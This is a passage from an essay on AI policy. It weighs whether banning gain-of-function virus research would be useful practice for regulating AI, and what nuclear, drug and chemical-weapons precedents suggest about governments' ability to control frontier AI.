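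*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a related forum discussion, adds that practising outside AI has lower stakes. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could antagonise the industry, or turn one political party into the "anti-AI party" and drive the other to oppose it. Colorado's experience with xAI and the Justice Department makes the worry about industry reasonable. But the discussion also notes that specialists in biological risk were mostly not treating a gain-of-function ban as practice for AI, and might prefer easier ways to make people safer.

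A practice run would also take time. Nearly ten years passed between the funding pause and the policy of May 2024, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade. The skills that carried over would mostly be political, such as drafting a bill and finding votes for it. An NIH reviewer with years of experience reviewing virus experiments could help test whether a chatbot provides dangerous information about pathogens, but would know little about whether an AI agent might escape its test environment.

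A more specific lesson from the pause concerns definitions. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange warned that an AI ban could fail if it covered artificial general intelligence but exempted "tool" AI, because companies would describe their projects as tools. A legislature could learn this from New York's Local Law 144 without waiting for a virus ban.

### Whether failing an easier task predicts failing a harder one

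Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argues in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that even alarming accidents would probably not lead governments to control AI adequately. Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. His argument draws heavily on governments' poor record on biological risk, even after COVID-19, and resembles the evidential reading of the precondition claim.

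AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under So8res's post that a government can handle one problem competently while failing at another that is objectively easier. He put the remaining hope of sensible action on AI at perhaps 10 per cent. A commenter called Mau gave the example of the effort to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It largely succeeded, though it was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since far more countries had reason to want bombs than modified viruses. Another reader objected, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, that the response to COVID-19 disappoints only people who had expected governments to act rationally and quickly.

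Mau's comparison weakens the evidential reading but doesn't defeat it. As another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and could put heavy pressure on their allies. A similar explanation might cover the bans on chemical weapons and on gases that damaged the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them." Many people want frontier AI, and it is very profitable. By that standard, success against chemical weapons would be weak evidence that governments could regulate OpenAI. Failure with viruses would be a worrying sign, since few people make much money from them.

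The three histories in this section can't establish how often strong regimes begin with lesser hazards. Only drugs and nuclear power led to licensing regimes that clearly governed a whole industry, and at most one of those, drugs, began with the lesser hazard. Even if these two had been drawn at random from all strong regimes, one in two would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. They are also famous cases, which make a poor sample. LawrenceC suspected that many of the sensible things governments have done attract no attention, and the same is probably true of attempts at control that failed early and left no agency behind.

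A single good counterexample could still refute a claim of necessity, and nuclear power comes close. A defender of the causal reading can answer that the AEC's control was poor, or that a state monopoly is too unlike the AI industry to count. The first answer is only partly convincing, because the AEC did make companies apply for permits and accept inspections, which is more than any government has required of frontier developers. The second is harder to dismiss. A closer test would be a government that imposed a costly safety duty on a profitable private industry without a disaster to rally support or an earlier success against the same companies. The cases here fall short of that test because drug regulation followed disasters, the government built the first reactors itself, and most of the disputed virus research was publicly funded.
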